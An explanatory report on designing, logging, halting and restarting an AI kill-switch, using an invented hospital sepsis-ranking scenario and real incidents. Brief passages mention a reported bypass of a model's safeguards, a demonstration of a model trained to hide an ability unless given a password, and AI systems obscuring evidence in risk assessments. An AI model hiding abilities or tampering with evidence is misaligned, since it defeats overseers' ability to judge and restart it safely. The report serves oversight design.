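In this invented example, a fault in ward 7's data feed shifts the pulse readings by one bed, so the model scores each patient on a neighbour's pulse. At 02:10 the ranking puts bed 12 first, although the patient there is sleeping comfortably. The nurse in charge stops the AI, and the recorder writes the following entry.

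| Field | Entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,209 | A gap in the numbers points to a missing entry |
| Kind of event | Stop by a person, not a test | Separates emergencies from drills, faults and automatic trips |
| Person | Staff member 2205 | Tells the manager whom to ask |
| Authority | Nurse in charge of ward 7, on the staff list of 1 March | Shows who held the right that night, even if the list changes later |
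| Authentication | Session opened at 19:04 with security key and PIN; key touched at 02:14:06 | Shows how strong the evidence of identity is |
| Reason | "Scores do not match patients", chosen at 02:14:31 | Tells the supplier where to start looking |
| Scope | All AI output on ward 7 | Shows which patients lost the early warnings |
| Command | Number 81946, given at 02:14:07 | Links the entry to the panel's own records |
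| Halt confirmed | Gateway shut at 02:14:08; notice on the screen at 02:14:09 | Shows how long the stop took |
| Versions | Model 4.3, ordering program 2.8, gateway 1.6 | Lets the supplier reproduce the fault |
| On the screen | Ranking of 02:10: 6 of 15 patients above the threshold, bed 12 first; full copy stored separately | Shows what the nurse was reacting to |
| Unfinished work | Four blood tests ordered at 02:10, no samples taken | Gives the ward a list to check by hand |
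| Earlier attempts | One at 02:13:51, refused because the panel could not read the key | Reveals faults and intruders |
| Protection | Fingerprint of the previous entry; recorder's signature | Exposes later changes |

The nurse first tried to stop the AI 16 seconds before the successful command, which took effect in two seconds, so stopping it took 18 seconds in all. A hospital that logged only successful commands would record a two-second shutdown and would not discover that its panel has trouble reading keys. Refused attempts can also reveal someone who is guessing PINs or trying to stop the AI on a ward they have no authority over.

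The panel prompts for a reason only after the halt, so that the prompt cannot delay it. If nobody answers within a minute, the recorder writes the entry without a reason. Nobody edits an entry afterwards. Corrections, fuller explanations and the restart each get a separate entry that cites number 5,209. The restart entry also includes the names of the two people who approved it.

Drills need a clear label. If each of the 40 wards runs a drill once a month and has two real emergencies a year, the log gains 480 drills and 80 emergencies a year, and without labels nobody could tell how often the AI goes wrong. The gateway can also shut because the panel's signal has stopped arriving. That entry should give the lost signal as the cause and leave the field for the person blank, so that a shutdown caused by a cut cable isn't mistaken for a nurse's decision.

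The source of the information matters for two of the fields. The gateway should supply the copy of the ranking, because it passed the ranking to the screen. If the ordering program supplied the copy, a fault in the program could put one ranking on the screen and another in the log. The times come from several clocks, so the recorder adds its own time to every message. Otherwise, if the panel's clock ran three seconds fast, the log could show the halt before the command.

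### What "immutable" usually means

Baqar and colleagues call their logs immutable but do not explain what makes them so. Anyone with full control of a computer can usually change or erase the files on it, so in practice "immutable" tends to mean that others can detect a change.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, sought to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might capture. An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, states that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries. It says this requires hardware that cannot overwrite what it has written, such as a writable CD-ROM, a write-once disk or a paper printout.

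A receipt printer in a locked cupboard would be a cheap safeguard for the ward, since it would print only a few lines a month. An intruder on the network could not erase what it had printed. But somebody with a key to the cupboard could remove the paper, and an auditor elsewhere could not easily check it. The other protections compensate by making missing or altered entries obvious to people who do not control the recorder.

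### Chaining the entries together

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can find two texts that share a fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

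*F*ᵢ = H(*F*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, H is the fingerprint calculation, and ‖ means the computer joins the two pieces before calculating. The table shows a new log with three shortened entries. The fingerprints are invented and four characters long, whereas real ones typically have 64.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13:51, stop refused, key not read | 7c1e | 7c1e |
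| 2 | 02:14:07, stop ordered by 2205 | a93f | 4b60 |
| 3 | 02:14:09, halt confirmed | 05d8 | c217 |

Suppose someone in the IT department changes 2205 to 3117 in entry 2, to blame a colleague. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 4b60, but the log still contains a93f, so the auditor can tell the entry was changed. The person who changed it can replace a93f with 4b60, but entry 3's fingerprint was calculated from a93f and no longer matches. If they also replace entry 3's fingerprint with c217, the whole log is consistent again.

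An auditor with only the log would now find no fault in it, but one who had written down 05d8 the previous evening would see that the log had changed. The chain therefore makes it possible to protect the whole log by keeping one short string where the editor cannot reach it.

Deleting the newest entries is easier than editing an entry, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If someone deletes entries 2 and 3, the log shows only a refused attempt, with no record of the stop.

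Sequence numbers expose some of these deletions. If entry 3 is deleted and the recorder then writes entry 4, the gap is visible. An intruder who controls the recorder can reuse the number 3, so it helps if the panel keeps its own count of stop commands. If the log goes from the panel's 17th stop to its 19th, a record is missing. But this gap appears only at the next stop, which may be months away.

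The recorder can shorten this delay by writing an entry every ten minutes, even when nothing has happened. Anyone who opens the log in the morning and sees that it ends at 02:10 then knows it is incomplete. The surest check is an outside witness that stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness has "3 entries, 05d8" and the hospital can produce only two, somebody has deleted one.

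### Keys that expire

Anyone can calculate a fingerprint, so a chain does not show who wrote it. The recorder can add a digital signature to each entry, but an intruder who takes over the recorder also gets its signing key and can sign a rewritten history.

Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses it to calculate an authentication code for the first entry, takes that key's fingerprint as the next key, and erases the old one. Since nobody can work out a key from its fingerprint, an intruder who arrives after entry 5,209 holds the key for entry 5,210 but cannot recover any earlier key. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can calculate all the others and check every entry.

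The intruder can still delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The intruder also cannot cut the log short and make it look as if it ended normally, because a normal ending needs a closing entry, and the key needed to write one at that position no longer exists.

The method does not protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. Schneier and Kelsey therefore describe the interval between reports to the trusted machine as something the designer can adjust. A portable device that is rarely online might report once a week. The hospital's log is small and its network nearly always works, so the recorder can send each entry immediately, and the changing keys protect entries written during a network failure.

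### Twenty fingerprints for a million entries

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor must work through every entry between it and a fingerprint the auditor already trusts. This is easy with 560 tests and emergencies a year, but the hospital may want the same log to cover every ranking that passes the gateway. If each of 40 wards gets a new ranking every five minutes, the log grows by 11,520 entries a day and reaches 1,048,576 in about three months.

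A Merkle tree makes such a log practical to check. The recorder computes a fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint, the root, covers the entire log.

In a log of four entries with fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the next level is *g* = H(*a* ‖ *b*) and *h* = H(*c* ‖ *d*), and the root is H(*g* ‖ *h*). To prove that the third entry is in the log, the hospital gives the auditor the entry, plus *d* and *g*. The auditor calculates *c* from the entry, then *h* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *g* and *h*, and compares the result with the root that a witness holds, because an altered entry would give a different root.

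Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. Four entries need two fingerprints, eight need three, and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) need 20. Twenty fingerprints of 32 bytes each take up 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach built such a log and filled it with 80 million events (*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2009). Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

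A second kind of proof shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries in yesterday's log. For a log of the same size, this proof needs at most 21 fingerprints. An intruder who rolled back the log and wrote a different history could not supply a valid proof.

The tree also protects privacy, because the hospital can show a regulator one ward's entry without revealing the others. However, the proof includes the fingerprint of a neighbouring entry, and an outsider could try to guess the text behind it. If the only unknown is a four-digit staff number, a computer can try all 10,000 possibilities in an instant. The recorder must therefore add a long random number to each entry, which makes guessing infeasible.

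### Who holds the latest fingerprint

The web already uses this arrangement on a large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate from a certification authority to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public Merkle-tree logs of these certificates. The logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the bank can monitor them and notice a certificate it never requested.

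A log operator can still cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Laurie and colleagues accept that their specification does not solve this, and that users have to trust each log to some extent. Crosby and Wallach suggest that the people who check the log share the fingerprints they have received with one another, or that the operator publish the latest fingerprint where everyone sees the same copy.

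The hospital could send its latest root every ten minutes to the model's supplier and to another hospital. Neither would learn anything about patients, and the two have little reason to conspire. The supplier would be unreliable as the only witness, since it may want to hide a fault in its model. Schneier and Kelsey also describe machines that record fingerprints of one another's logs in their own, so that rewriting one log means rewriting them all. This would work between hospitals but would add less protection between 40 wards under one IT department, because the same few people could rewrite every log.

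A witness helps only if someone compares the copies. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log nobody audits is not tamper-evident, because an operator who knows that a fingerprint will never be checked can change anything it covers. They allow for spot checks, which work well against repeated tampering. If an auditor checks a random tenth of the entries, someone who alters 20 of them has only a 12% chance of escaping notice (0.9²⁰), but someone who alters one has a 90% chance. A person covering up an incident would probably alter a single entry, so the hospital should have every stop audited and use sampling only for the routine rankings.

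The log of Dobrin and Chmiel's Unfireable Safety Kernel combines several of these protections. The kernel signs each entry with its own key, and the chain of entries also carries a signature from an operator key that the kernel does not hold. An intruder who took over the kernel could make it approve everything, but could not produce a chain that passes a check against the operator's public key. Outsiders can also use the policy and the request to work out what the kernel should have decided, and compare that with the decision it signed. The log comes with 18 integrity tests, one of which confirms that deleting the newest entries changes the root.

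The paper describes a log that gains an entry for every action the kernel allows. When the kill-switch is engaged, the kernel refuses every action, so the log would gain no entries, just as it would if the agent had nothing to do. The hospital's recorder therefore has to log refusals and the shutdown itself.

The hospital must also choose who holds its operator key. The IT staff who run the recorder should not hold it, because the second signature would then add no protection. The medical records office might be a sensible choice. Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype that would require several people to sign, to keep a single key holder from misusing the key.

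### When the record gets in the way

Logging can delay a kill-switch, because many programs write an entry and wait for confirmation before they act. If the gateway did this, a full disk on the recorder would hold up the nurse's command. The gateway should shut first, then send its message to the recorder and carry on without waiting for a reply. Laurie and colleagues separate action from confirmation in a similar way. A browser can accept a signed receipt from the log at once, and someone can check later that the certificate is in the log.

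For a restart, the order should be reversed, with the gateway reopening only after the recorder has confirmed the entry. Keeping the gateway shut for another second does no harm.

The right response is less clear if the recorder breaks while the AI is running normally, though an alarm seems enough. Shutting the gateway would be stricter, but the ward would lose its early warnings because of a fault that harms no patient. Someone planning an unrecorded stop could disable the recorder first, but the witnesses would notice the missing ten-minute entries, and the panel and the gateway can each store their last few hundred messages.

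Cutting the power can destroy the record of why someone cut it. Computers often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so the recorder should write each entry to disk immediately and have a battery that lasts a few minutes. It should also save a short entry as soon as the gateway shuts, before the nurse has chosen a reason, so that the hospital loses only the details if the power then fails. An entry cut off halfway by a power failure will look like tampering, so the recorder should keep the fragment, label it as incomplete and continue the chain from the last whole entry.

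The AI's server also holds evidence, such as the orders the program was about to send. Much of it is in memory and is lost when the power goes off. Once the gateway has shut, there is usually time to copy it before anyone switches the server off.

Health data creates the most difficult conflict, because the chain is meant to last unchanged, while the hospital must eventually delete patient data. The recorder therefore keeps patient data out of the chain. It encrypts each recorded ranking with a different random key, stores it outside the log, and logs only the fingerprint of the encrypted version. When the data must be deleted, the hospital destroys the key, which makes every copy of that ranking unreadable, including those on old backups. The chain still passes its checks.

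Schneier and Kelsey use part of this technique. They calculate the chain from encrypted entries, so someone can check it without being able to read the entries. They can also give a reader the keys to only some kinds of entry, so an auditor could see when stops happened but not which patients were on the list. However, their keys all derive from one starting secret, so a hospital that wants to destroy keys separately needs independent ones.

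Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove whole entries. Each branch of the tree carries a summary of its entries, and the fingerprints cover this summary too. If the summary gave the latest expiry date on the branch, the hospital could delete the branch after that date, and an auditor could still confirm that every deleted entry had expired.

Some nurses might hesitate to press the switch if managers could browse the log to see who presses it most often. The hospital can let only people who are reviewing a particular stop see the log.

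### What a perfect log cannot show

These protections don't ensure that an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can put garbage into the log, and the tree will preserve it. If a colleague borrowed the nurse's key and knew the PIN, the entry for 02:14 names the wrong person, even though every fingerprint and signature in it is valid. The nurse may also have chosen a false reason to cover a mistake.

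A log also cannot rule out that the person was misled. Suppose someone phones the ward, claims to be from the IT department and asks for the ranking to be switched off for urgent maintenance. The nurse presses the switch in good faith, and the log records a genuine stop by an authorised person, with no trace of the call. One reason to keep a copy of the screen is that it helps when the misleading information came from the AI, but it does not record what people are told by phone or in person.

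A record of button presses also omits the times when somebody should have pressed the button and did not. Perez describes a man whose shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and who later died. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without touching the marked stop button. Investigators could see this on surveillance video, but a log of the button would have been blank for that period.

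### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify when the system may present a risk and to monitor how it works in use. A record of a shutdown would often serve both purposes, but the article does not mention shutdowns or require tamper-evident logs.

The law sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The law has no equivalent requirement to identify a nurse who turns off a sepsis ranking.

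Article 19 requires providers, such as the model's supplier, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, such as the hospital. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The sepsis model would probably fall under the later date, as medical-device software.

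The Omnibus may also weaken the duties for such products. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit certain articles because product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit Articles 12 and 19, among others, but not Article 26, so the hospital itself would still have to keep logs. Data-protection law continues to apply.

The hospital should do more than these rules require. Six months is too short, because an injury claim may arrive years later. The gateway and the panel belong to the hospital, so a lawyer might argue that their records are not logs of the AI system. The supplier holds the model's logs and in many cases could lawfully delete them after six months. The hospital would then know exactly when the stop happened but be unable to reproduce the fault. A contract can require the supplier to keep the logs longer. Stop entries contain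 little personal data and can reasonably be kept for years, but copies of the rankings should be deleted sooner unless they concern a stop under investigation.

### The recorder in an automated car

Carmakers must follow a much more exact rule, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's input. Every car with such a system must have a recorder that shows whether the system or the driver was in control.

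The car's recorder stores an entry whenever the system turns on or off. If the driver switched it off, the entry shows whether they used the dedicated control or steered, braked or accelerated. The recorder also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and each time the system asks the driver to take over. Every entry includes a reason, a date and a time accurate to within a second, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a severe crash, remain readable without the car's main power supply, and be protected against manipulation such as erasure.

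This is close to what the ward needs, except that the car's recorder does not identify the driver. Investigators can usually establish who was driving, but a dozen people may pass a nurses' station in an hour, so the hospital has to record who used the switch.

The requests to take over are worth copying because they are logged even when the driver does nothing. The hospital's recorder could likewise log every warning that appears at the nurses' station, such as a notice that a fifth of the patients have no score, and how long somebody took to respond. If nobody responded, the log would at least show that the ward had a reason to stop the AI and how long the warning stayed on the screen.

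## What happens to the work once the AI is stopped, and who may restart it?

Stopping the sepsis ranking removes bad advice, but the ward still needs someone to notice when a patient gets worse. Staff who have used the ranking for a year may be in the habit of checking the top of the list first and the other beds less often. Some will be out of practice at spotting sepsis from a chart, and recent recruits may never have worked on the ward without the list. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from breast screening, where radiologists became worse at detecting disease because they relied too heavily on image-reading software.

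A blank screen adds a different danger. The list normally shows who is at risk, so staff may take an empty one to mean that nobody is. Perez found a rule for this kind of ambiguity in an 1898 railway rule book. Crews warned an approaching train by fixing small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no other signal followed, treat its absence as a sign of danger. Ward staff should likewise treat a patient without a score as unchecked.

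The loss may still be smaller than it feels. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) notes that research had not yet shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes. But a ward that has arranged its work around a ranking can be worse off without it than a ward that never had one.

### A safe state for the ward

The ward has reached its safe state when:

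- no AI output is reaching the ward or the laboratory, and nobody is still working from an old list
- a member of staff has dealt with every order the program had already placed
- every patient has a recent score that a nurse worked out by hand
- all of this would continue if the AI's equipment lost power.

The last condition is easy to forget. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Perez recounts that the engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

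The hospital could make a similar mistake by having nurses enter their manual scores on a tablet that depends on the ordering program's server. If the IT department shut that server down, the nurses would lose their fallback too, whereas paper forms would still work.

### The halt, in order

The gateway has to block new output first. Otherwise, fresh orders keep arriving while staff deal with the old ones.

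The stockbroker Knight Capital had this problem on 1 August 2012. Its software was conventional code, not a trained model, but it acted faster than people could follow. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how a technician installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. An old function on the eighth server no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders to the market.

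Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it behaved abnormally, and staff looked for the fault while it kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

After the halt, Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

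On the ward, the second step is to mark the old advice as withdrawn. The notice on the screen should tell staff what to do, for example: "Sepsis ranking off since 02:14. No patient has been cleared. Start paper scores." Copies of the ranking may also remain on phones and printed handover sheets, and someone has to collect or cross out each one.

The third step is to settle the pending orders. The right action depends on how far each one has got.

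| State of the order | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Still in the gateway | The gateway deletes it and adds it to a list for the nurse |
| At the laboratory, no sample taken | A nurse or doctor checks the patient, then cancels the order or places it again in their own name |
| Sample taken | The laboratory runs the test, and a doctor reads the result without relying on the AI's score |
| Treatment already started | A doctor reviews the treatment |

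Aviation regulators treat work in progress similarly. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

In the example from the hospital's log, the AI had ordered four blood tests at 02:10, and nobody had taken the samples. Cancelling all four with one click would be unwise because the pulse readings had shifted by one bed, so a patient next to bed 12 may be the one who is seriously ill. The fault may also have kept a sick patient off the list. Once staff know the cause, they should recheck everyone the AI has scored since the fault began, including patients for whom it ordered nothing.

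Perez proposes a delay before some actions become irreversible, so that people have time to intervene. If the gateway had held each automatic order for five minutes, the nurse's stop at 02:14 would have blocked all four. But every genuine test would also start five minutes later.

The fourth step is to tell people that the AI has stopped. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. According to Perez, the alarm worked, but the passengers saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The panel should therefore show the nurse that the AI has stopped. The ward's doctor, the duty manager and the laboratory also need a message. Without one, the laboratory's staff might assume that the lack of orders means a quiet night.

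The last step is to start manual scoring. Wong and colleagues note that older warning systems used simple clinical rules, and a nurse can apply such rules with a paper card. If each patient takes four minutes, one nurse needs an hour to score the ward's 15 patients. The nurse should begin with those whose last check was longest ago. Stopping the AI in the whole building would mean scoring 600 patients, which takes 40 hours of nursing time. Repeating this every four hours would occupy ten nurses full-time.

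### Stopping only part of the system

That drawback is a good reason to stop only as much of the AI as necessary. Regulators sometimes take this approach with cars. Perez describes an American recall of two million Teslas in which a software update added warnings and restrictions to a steering feature while every car stayed on the road. The hospital also has several options other than stopping the AI completely.

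| What stops | When it fits | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| All AI output on one ward | That ward's data feed is faulty | The fault is in the model, which every ward shares |
| Automatic orders only | The program orders too many tests, but the scores match the patients | The scores are wrong, so the ranking still misleads staff |
| Action without approval: the program suggests tests and a nurse confirms each one | Staff trust the scores but want to watch the orders | Nurses are too busy to check and approve everything |
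| All AI output in the building | The model is wrong, or the patients have changed everywhere | The hospital lacks the staff for manual scoring |

A nurse who cannot tell where the fault is should stop all the AI systems on the ward. Staff can restart the harmless parts once they know more about the fault.

In April 2020, the committee for clinical AI at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, deactivated a sepsis model from the medical-records company Epic. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the model had begun to give spurious alerts because the coronavirus pandemic changed the patient population and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

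Wong and colleagues add that nurses had reported too many alerts, and that the pause came three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission. They also counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. Between three weeks before each hospital system's first case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

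The count does not show that the extra alerts were false, because Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are too busy to respond to them.

A narrower stop is possible only if someone has built the controls for it in advance. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available because it could withdraw models individually.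 Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for identifying users' nationality.

The hospital's gateway has the same limitation. If the ordering program sent the rankings for all 40 wards in one file, the gateway could only pass or block the whole file. Each message therefore needs a ward number and a label marking it as a ranking or an order.

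### What makes a fallback real

A usable fallback needs defined conditions for switching to it, trained staff, and exercises without the AI. Without those exercises, a hospital that plans to revert to manual scoring may not know whether its staff can do it.

A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, under which staff should switch. Knight had no triggers, although its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff then watched an unusual position grow on a monitoring screen that did not display the firm's limits. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

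On the ward, a trigger for stopping the AI could be two patients whose pulse on the screen differs from the pulse at the bedside by more than 20 beats a minute. Other faults are visible only across many patients. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. On a ward of 15, that is a rise from about one patient to three, which could easily be chance, but across 600 patients it is a rise from 54 to 126, so someone should monitor the hospital's total. Staff should also be free to stop the AI when no trigger applies but something looks wrong.

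Staff who are trained to do the work by hand have to be on duty when the AI stops. If only the older nurses can score by hand, each shift needs at least one of them until the others have learned. The plan should also name the person who calls in extra staff if the AI is stopped across the whole building.

In exercises held both by day and at night, the ward works part of a shift without the ranking while a second team watches it elsewhere in case the ward misses something. This keeps staff in practice and shows how long the first round of scores takes. The hospital must also clear any test data from its systems afterwards. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and mistakenly kept using it when trading began on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

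The fallback may have to last much longer than a night. Fable 5, for example, was unavailable for 19 days. Ten nurses could hardly spend that long only scoring patients, so the hospital needs a second fallback for long stops, such as a simple rule-based alert or an earlier version of the model. Neither would help with the shifted pulse readings if it used the same data feed. Perez argues that hospitals should have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI outage, such as enough to triage patients, even if it is below the normal level.

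### What has to be true before a restart

A restart deserves more scrutiny than a stop, partly because there is more time to check it, and partly because restarting a faulty AI brings the fault back just when staff believe that someone has fixed it. If a nurse stops an AI that was working properly, the ward falls back on a method it has practised.

Aviation regulators make the same distinction. Perez notes that they grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. The American regulator lifted its ban 20 months later, after a software change, new pilot training and a fresh certification. When it grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires in 2013, it required a modified battery system before the planes could fly again, but did not make airlines wait for the accident investigation to finish. In both cases, the aircraft's return depended on dealing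 with the danger rather than on reaching a set date.

For the shifted pulse readings, the hospital could require evidence of three things. The first is that the repair works. To show this, the IT department would replay the stored data from that night, reproduce the error, and show that it disappears with the repair in place.

The second is that nothing is left over from before the stop. An eight-hour halt covers 96 rounds of scoring. If the ordering program saved the orders blocked during that time, opening the gateway would release them all at once.

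The third is a period of silent running, in which the model scores patients but the gateway shows the results only to the people checking them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider this before using a model in a new clinical setting, and it also suits a restart. If checkers compare 300 pulse readings with the bedside monitors and find no mismatch, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, provided the checks are independent. The ward produces 300 readings in 100 minutes, but these aren't independent, because they are 20 readings from each of the same 15 patients. Checks after patients have changed beds would be more informative.

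Silent running takes longer when the doubt is about the accuracy of the model's scores, as it was in Michigan. Suppose that one patient per ward develops sepsis each week, and the hospital wants to check the model's scores for 20 such patients. Silent running would take 20 weeks on one ward but half a week across all 40 wards.

If nobody finds the cause, the hospital could restore the ranking after a longer silent run but keep automatic orders off, which limits the harm if the fault comes back.

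The AI should return in stages, first with the ranking on one ward, then the ranking everywhere, and automatic orders last. Anthropic's models also came back in stages. Mythos 5 returned to a set of American organisations after government approval on 26 June, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

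In that case, the government had acted on narrow evidence, a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. A government testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. But the new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

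Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the company could not know at first what it would have to prove. A hospital can avoid this problem by writing down, soon after each stop, what evidence would allow a restart.

### Who decides, and why the AI does not

The hospital's rule that two people must approve a restart works best if the two have different expertise. One should be a senior clinician who can judge whether the scores make sense, and the other an engineer who understands the repair. The supplier should provide evidence but have no vote, because it has an interest in getting its product back into use. Perez found no AI law or policy that specifies who may authorise a return to service.

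No AI component may issue the restart command, because the AI's output could then end the halt. The IT department should therefore include the restart command among the targets when it searches for paths from the model. It should look in particular for software that automatically restarts crashed programs. Such software may restart the ordering program, but it must not be able to open the gateway.

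The AI can also influence a restart by shaping the evidence. Perez cites a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a secret password. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently afterwards. For the hospital, this would matter mainly if the supplier switched to a language model. Perez also quotes Anthropic's safety policy, which warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while being able to obscure evidence. The policy's remedy is a very high standard of evidence, but Perez considers this a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

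The two approvers should therefore work from the gateway's records and the bedside monitors, not from a summary that the halted system wrote. A separate AI tool could help them search the logs if they check its findings against the original entries. The repair may contain AI, as Anthropic's classifier did, as long as people test it and decide.

### Do strict restart rules discourage stopping?

If getting the AI back takes all day, a nurse may hesitate to turn it off. Some invented numbers show that this hesitation can be reasonable. Suppose that leaving a faulty AI running does 300 units of harm, and that each hour without a working AI does 100. Losing a faulty ranking costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that the AI is faulty and *C* is the cost of an unnecessary outage, the nurse should stop it when

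*p* × 300 > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*C* + 300).

With a one-hour outage, *C* is 100, and the nurse should stop the AI if the chance of a fault is above 25%. With an eight-hour outage, *C* is 800 and the threshold rises to 73%. A slow restart would therefore cancel much of the benefit of making the stop fast.

The hospital can lower the threshold without giving up the checks, most effectively by adding a short restart procedure for stops that turn out to be unfounded. If the two approvers can compare the readings, confirm that no old orders are waiting and reopen the gateway within 30 minutes, the threshold falls to 14%. To keep staff from using this procedure to avoid investigations, the hospital could disallow it when the same ward has stopped its AI twice in a week.

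A better fallback also lowers the threshold for stopping the AI. If good manual scoring cuts the harm of an outage from 100 units an hour to 20, the threshold for an eight-hour outage falls from 73% to 35%. Partial stops lower it too, since turning off only the automatic orders does the ward little harm.

Restart rules are probably not the main reason people hesitate to stop an AI. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, and the pilots can usually try again within minutes. Yet Perez cites research that found pilots abandon the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

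The nurse may also worry about being blamed for a long outage. The hospital should make clear that the nurse is responsible only for the decision to stop the AI, and the approvers for how long it stays off. Finlayson and colleagues recommend telling clinicians who report a problem that it has been noted and what action followed. The hospital should tell the nurse by the day after a stop what the investigation has found so far, even if the AI was working properly.

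## Will the switch work, and will anyone use it in time?

A kill-switch on a quiet ward may go unused for months, and it can break in that time without anyone noticing. For example, the relay that should cut the cable to the ward might weld shut, so that pressing the button no longer opens it. Engineers have a good method for estimating how often a device will fail this way. Estimating whether a person will press a working switch in time is harder, and the evidence on that is less reassuring.

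### How likely is the switch to be broken?

A broken cable from the panel is noticed quickly, because the gateway loses its steady signal and closes within seconds. But a welded relay looks normal until someone tests the switch or needs it. In the lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain how to measure the risk from hidden faults like this one, using the average probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that a safety device is out of order when somebody needs it, and it equals the share of time the device spends broken.

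Let λ be the number of hidden faults per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests, and assume that every test finds any fault and someone repairs it at once. The chance that the device has failed by *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This chance rises in an almost straight line from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, so its average is half of λ*T*:

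average probability of failure ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

With 0.000002 hidden faults per hour (one in about 57 years) and a test every 8,760 hours (once a year), the switch would have a 0.0088 probability of failing when needed, or about 1 in 114.

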